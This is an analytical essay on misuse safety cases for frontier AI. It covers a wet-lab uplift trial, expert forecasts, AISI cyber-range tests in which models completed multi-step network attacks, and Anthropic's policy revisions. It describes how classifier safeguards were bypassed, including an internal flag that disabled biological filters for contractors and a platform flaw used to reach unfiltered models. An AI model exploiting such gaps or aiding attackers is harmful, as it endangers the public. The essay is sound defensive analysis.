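The models appeared more useful on single tasks:

| Task | With language models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
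|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +4 (−6 to +13) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the result for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059) and is significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with language models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, people with language models did better at 21 of them. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

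### Why help with single tasks did not show up in the total

In the language-model arm, 53 people learned to grow cells, compared with 42 in the internet arm. This could not raise the number who completed the core sequence by much, because the sequence also required assembling the DNA, a harder step that only 12 people in the language-model arm managed. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for that step.

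Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also points out that so few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could swing the result. Two more successes in the language-model arm would have put it ahead.

Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks predicts overall rates of 1.2% with the internet alone and 2.0% with language models, far below the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The prediction is too low because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and because nobody could attempt the virus task without first growing cells.

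The trial tested only part of the chain. The organisers supplied the laboratory, the materials and the DNA for the virus task, so participants never had to use the results of one task in the next. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project. Participants also may not have got the most out of the models, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, and participants in both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

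The result is also weak evidence about trained actors. A trained biologist can already grow cells, may need help with only one difficult point, and is more likely to notice when a model recommends the wrong material. In OpenAI's earlier study of written attack plans, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Righetti, writing for METR, expects laboratory trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original work is harder to define.

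Righetti also says that such trials take too long to run before every release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He suggests running them about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than his figure for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. He adds that the plan works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not suit a model that anyone can download.

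### What the forecasters expected

The trial also tested expert judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
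|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner. A single trial with few virologists does not show that experts are generally worse than superforecasters, but it is a good reason not to accept an expert's estimate of an untested step just because they know the subject. At least the forecasters erred on the side of caution, since a developer who had used their figures would have overestimated the danger.

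Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the result. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without, the median would be 0.7%. The forecasters therefore thought a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. The risk may rise less than the success rate partly because the question included laboratory accidents, which can happen without a novice attacker.

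The forecasters' answers became much more alike after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. A developer should not treat this agreement as independent support, because by then the forecasters were all relying on the same trial.

### Fitting the stages together

Someone who could complete every stage separately might still fail to combine them, which is one of the main arguments in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Each stage of a weapons programme needs different skills, and a product that survives one stage may spoil in the next. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people cannot fully put it into words. Some of it belongs to a team rather than any one member and tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

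Her main evidence is the Soviet programme. One institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not make it until some of the designers came to work beside them. They then had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions through long experiments, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

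This is good evidence that written instructions were not enough, even for a state with trained staff. It supports adding a separate step to the pathway for fitting the stages together, instead of assuming that an actor who can do each stage can do the whole. If half of the actors who could do every stage would fail to fit them together, the overall chance of success would halve.

But the evidence comes from factories producing weapons on a military scale, and someone attempting a smaller attack might avoid much of that difficulty. The argument also does not show how much today's models help with coordination. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises other analysts for judging a threat by one early stage, and the same criticism applies to a developer who assumes without testing that integration will stop everyone. The safety case should record integration as another untested step.

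### Testing whole chains in cyber ranges

Cyberattacks are easier to test from start to finish, because evaluators can build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and let a model attack it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a range named The Last Ones, where the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

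| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ranges can reveal differences that are very hard to detect in tests of single skills. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the whole attack three times in ten would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and one that completed it six times in ten would succeed at each step about 98% of the time. Evaluators would need roughly a thousand trials of each version to detect that difference at a single step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*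 reports that the newer Mythos Preview had already solved all six of the longest single-skill tasks every time. Those tasks therefore could not have measured any further progress.

A model can also look closer to the frontier on single tasks than on cyber ranges. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on single tasks, but only one from almost seven months earlier on the ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the wider gap as weaker evidence because there are few ranges.

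A model that fails a hard test may still be able to complete a misuse pathway. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks on exploiting a browser component, yet it completed The Last Ones, a test of attacking a weakly defended network, once in ten attempts. It would therefore have been wrong to treat the browser skill as a bottleneck for attacking such a network.

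When a model gets stuck in a range, the later steps remain untested. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range about industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network. The failure was therefore no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the range. AISI also notes that a stall does not show whether the model lacked the skill for one step or could not keep a long plan going.

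Evaluators can test later steps separately by starting some runs further along the chain. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested breaking into websites separately from spreading through a network after a break-in. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16% of the website tasks and 32% of the network tasks. With hints about where the weaknesses were, it solved 33% and 46%. The scores with hints give a rough idea of what the system might achieve for an attacker who already knows something about the target.

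Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges, has stronger defences, and its designers planted no route through it. Both Astra models completed it in every run not interrupted by technical problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this range, with 95% confidence. The models also devised new techniques, so a fault tree of known routes would have missed some of what they did. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), the result supported the conclusion that both models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

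Even this test did not cover a whole attack. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, and no human defenders were watching. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

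A developer could still argue that attackers would fail to get in or would be caught, but it would need separate evidence for either claim. Until it has that evidence, the cautious assumption is that the model can fully help attackers both get in and avoid detection. AISI plans to test the first step, getting in, directly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one inside.

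## Deciding what to do when no step can be shown to be out of reach

In biology, tests often leave a developer unable to prove either safety or danger. The model does too well for the developer to claim that some step still stops a novice, but the tests are too unlike real work to show that a novice would succeed. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but it can't argue strongly from those passes that the risk is high either.

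Take a variant of the running example, in which a new model gives no help with planning, materials or deployment. It does write specifications for a contractor, and experts disagree about whether a contractor could work from them. If the specifications are useless, the novice's chance of causing the harm stays at 0.001. If they are good, the chance of getting the product made rises from 0.05 to 0.3:

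```
Specifications useless   0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4  =  0.001
Specifications good      0.5 × 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.4  =  0.006
Added by the model, with two novices a year      =  0 or 0.01
```

The limit is 0.001 extra attacks a year, and the model adds either none or ten times the limit, depending on whether the specifications are useful. To keep the expected number of extra attacks within the limit, the developer would have to be at least 90% sure that the specifications are useless, and it cannot get that confidence from experts who disagree.

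The developer can withhold the model, test it further, restrict who uses it, or release it with safeguards. Withholding it avoids the added risk to the public but also gives up all the benefits.

Further testing is worth considering when the result could arrive before the decision. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. A late result is still useful if it shows that the older model helped novices, because a newer model can presumably help them at least as much. A finding that the older model didn't help is less useful, because the newer one still might.

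Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. Anthropic has used both restricted access and safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 is generally available with broader blocking classifiers, which are programs that detect and stop dangerous exchanges, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation.

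### Who bears the doubt

Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It applied the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, had the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

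OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as "High" in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, and it did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025. Less than a year before the ChatGPT agent decision, when tests of o1-preview also left the question open, OpenAI had rated that model only "medium".

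Like the burden of proof, a default rule of this kind matters only when the evidence is inconclusive:

| What the tests establish | Default: act only if danger is proved | Default: act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| Neither | No extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |
| The model has the capability | Extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |

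The first default puts the risk from uncertainty on the public, who may be exposed to a dangerous model while testing continues. The second puts it on the developer, which may pay for unnecessary safeguards, and on its honest customers, such as a biologist whose legitimate question a classifier may block.

The second default also gives the developer a reason to test well, because it can drop the extra safeguards only with good evidence that they aren't needed. That incentive weakens once the safeguards are running and have proved affordable. More than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still said only that its models may have crossed the same threshold.

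How much doubt should trigger a precaution depends on how much benefit would be lost by taking it. Suppose classifiers take away 1 unit of benefit from legitimate users and would prevent 900 units of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth using whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 900. If the only way to prevent the same harm were a long pause that took away 100 units of benefit, the chance would have to be above 1 in 9. So it is unsurprising that both companies took precautions when the remedy was a classifier. Taking precautions by default is much harder to justify when the remedy is a pause.

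### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, and that it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic could take precautions on its own while unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but that uncertainty made a weak case for asking everyone else to take them too.

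The company's two other reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example, the company cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened.

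The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing the model. Like the total-risk rule, this recommendation covers the overall chance of harm and leaves the individual steps to the developer's argument. Anthropic does not define "strong" and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, so it suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

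For these known weapons, the change makes little practical difference, because Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it says would be adequate is wider for novel weapons. It recommends that the industry protect models well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, with security roughly one level below the one RAND considered impossible, but its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

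Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, and assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together. In each report, Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment is a useful check because a company in a careless industry could truthfully say that it added little risk, even though the industry as a whole was dangerous.

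Critics object mainly to the loss of a firm commitment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports several complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandons the promise to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, including very aggressive filtering of biology requests and the delay in releasing Mythos. A later revision of the policy clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

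Those examples show that the company has made sacrifices without being forced to, but being free to pause is weaker than being required to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular crossing should not count, because commitments exist to guard against rationalising in a rush to release. thezvi accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger justification for it when a model is about to cross a threshold.

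The critics are right that outsiders lost a way to check whether the "if" in an if-then commitment had happened and whether the company then did what it promised. A rating such as "low" has no agreed numerical meaning and does not commit the company to anything. But the new reports partly correct a weakness in the old policy, under which a verdict on a capability threshold determined which safeguards a model had to have but did not show whether those safeguards worked.

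### Putting a safeguard where the missing step was

Once a developer stops claiming that the model cannot help, it needs something else to stop the actor. Safeguards can do this by adding a step to the pathway. In the example, a novice who wants a specification from the model now needs two things:

```
The novice gets a usable specification from the model
   = the model is able to write one      (the developer concedes this)
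     AND
     the novice gets it past the safeguards
```

The developer no longer has to settle the experts' disagreement, because it assumes the worst about what the model can do. The safety case then depends entirely on how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a case of this kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then puts that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the required effort would deter or stop people who want to misuse the system. The result is an estimate of the remaining risk, which the developer can compare with a limit.

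With invented figures for the novice, the calculation might run as follows. The red team typically needs 60 hours to obtain a usable specification. The developer estimates that one novice in twenty has the patience and skill to put in that much work, and that the rest give up or get caught:

```
Two novices a year, no safeguards       2 × 0.005         =  0.01
One in twenty gets past the safeguards  2 × 0.05 × 0.005  =  0.0005
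```

The added risk falls to half the limit. The estimate that one novice in twenty would get through is the weakest part of the case, since nobody has surveyed would-be attackers about how long they would keep trying. But a reviewer can see how far off the estimate could be before the case fails. The added risk would still meet the limit if one novice in ten got through, but not if one in five did.

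The 60-hour figure could also be wrong, because it depends on who is attacking. In the safety case for inability, Clymer and colleagues singled out the assumption that a red team is about as good as real users. thezvi took the August Risk Report to suggest that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new ways past Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other methods. A developer that relied only on its own testers would probably overestimate the effort an attacker needs.

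The figure can also change suddenly. Someone who finds a way past the safeguards may publish it, and others can then copy it with little effort. Suppose this raises the share of novices who get through from 5% to 80% until the developer fixes the problem. While the method works, the added risk is 0.008 per year. If this happens once a year and the fix takes two weeks, the year's total is about 0.0008, which is within the limit. If the fix takes a month, the total is about 0.0011, which exceeds the limit.

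The speed of repair is therefore part of the safety case. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a developer that keeps updating its risk estimate after release, so that a newly discovered weakness raises the estimate and prompts a response. Anthropic has some of the protections this requires. It pays people who report weaknesses that work across many kinds of request, runs more powerful classifiers over past exchanges, and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of trouble.

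An argument that safeguards work is easier to test than an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is slow, dangerous and hard to interpret. Testing a safeguard means checking whether a dangerous answer gets through, which testers can do every week and outsiders can help with. But a weakness in a safeguard can appear at any time, while a model that really lacks an ability usually stays that way until somebody improves it.

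### The route that the classifiers did not cover

The calculation assumes that every novice encounters the safeguards, but Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that a large group of contractors had not. Its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers to produce training data. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026.

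The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the relatively unskilled actors in Anthropic's lower threshold. Anthropic thinks such an actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

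The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so nobody reviewing the logs would have seen anything wrong.

On a fault tree, the ways to reach the model belong under an OR gate:

```
An actor gets dangerous help from the model, by ANY of these routes
   Public products            classifiers on
   Vetted, exempted users     classifiers off, after manual checks
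   Feedback contractors       classifiers off until April 2026
   Stolen model weights       no classifiers
```

A barrier on the first route does not block the others. Anthropic's February Risk Report covered the classifiers, the vetting of exempted users and the protection of the weights, but the company later said the report had left out the feedback platforms. Its rating for known weapons, "very low but not negligible", was therefore based on an incomplete tree of routes. In August the company changed its assessment of the February risk to "low".

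Anthropic then looked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors and weaker evidence about red-teamers. The figures imply that about 378 red-teaming transcripts were flagged, of which staff sampled 30. Finding nothing concerning in those 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with around 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. Anthropic named a red-teaming role as the likely route for an attacker, because a red-teamer can ask for dangerous information without arousing suspicion. Reading all 378 would have been modest work for a company of this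 size.

Anthropic also considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes that meaningful help with a weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. thezvi disagrees because an attacker may be stuck on one point that a single conversation could resolve. The running example supports this objection, since the novice needs only one good specification. Short conversations are reassuring only if the developer has shown that a short answer could not resolve any bottleneck on the pathway.

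In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in the same platforms to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Anthropic rightly concludes that other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist. thezvi goes further and suspects that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them. A safety case therefore needs a separate branch, with its own probability, for "any other way to reach the model". In the example, the added risk is already 0.0005 with the safeguards working. If a route the classifiers didn't cover let one more novice in twenty get the model's help, the total would reach the limit of 0.001, however strong the classifiers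 were on the public product.

A developer can reduce that probability by listing every system that sends traffic to a model and comparing the list with the systems that report to the classifiers. It can also send harmless test messages through each route to check that the classifiers catch them. Such a test would probably have exposed the flag within days, whereas more red-teaming of the public product would not have found it.

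### When the conclusion is right and the case does not prove it

If no one misused the feedback platforms, the world was about as safe in February as Anthropic said it was, but the February report did not prove this because its argument left out a route. A reviewer therefore has to judge both whether the conclusion is true and whether the case gives enough reason to believe it.

METR's reviews of the Risk Reports keep these judgements separate. The reviews cover misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and the automation of AI research rather than misuse, but they show how the two judgements can differ.

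In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of the February section on automated research, where Anthropic had rated the risk "very low". Anthropic had shared unpublished evidence with METR, including an internal review, some monitoring results, and the questions from a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considered this evidence and Anthropic's planned changes but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

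In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

Agreement that a risk is low can also go out of date. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the next model could make the conclusion false, even if the company repeats all the same arguments and tests. The same would be true of a misuse case in which the company attributed the low risk to its classifiers when the real obstacle was that novices could not use the answers.

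In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had judged that they had not crossed it. This is another zone of ambiguity, and Anthropic (2026) had anticipated it in February, when it said that ruling out its earlier threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

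The reviewers had different levels of access, which affects how much weight their agreement should carry. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. The November review drew on extensive unpublished data. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

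A useful outside review of the weapons sections would examine the list of routes before examining how strong the barriers are. If a reviewer had asked in February which groups could access a model without classifiers, they might have found the gap two months earlier.

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. A high-assurance case is one strong enough to show that the chance of catastrophe is very small. Greenblatt, who was writing about existential risk, argued that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably not manage to produce such cases and will probably carry on without them. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy fits this prediction, since the company now says it cannot commit on its own to everything it recommends.

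One reply is that a safety case can be useful without reaching high assurance. thezvi was sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed position after reading the August one, because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of alarming information. Other developers can now check their own feedback platforms for the fault it described, which Anthropic says is partly why it published the report.

The reply is a convincing reason to write safety cases but a much less convincing reason to release a model. An honest but incomplete case shows decision-makers which doubts remain, but somebody still has to decide whether those doubts are small enough. In the example, the developer could commit to restricting access if the red team's time fell from 60 hours to below 20, or if a published way past the safeguards kept working for more than two weeks. The developer could make both commitments without settling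 what the model can do for a novice, and an outsider with access to the test results could check both.
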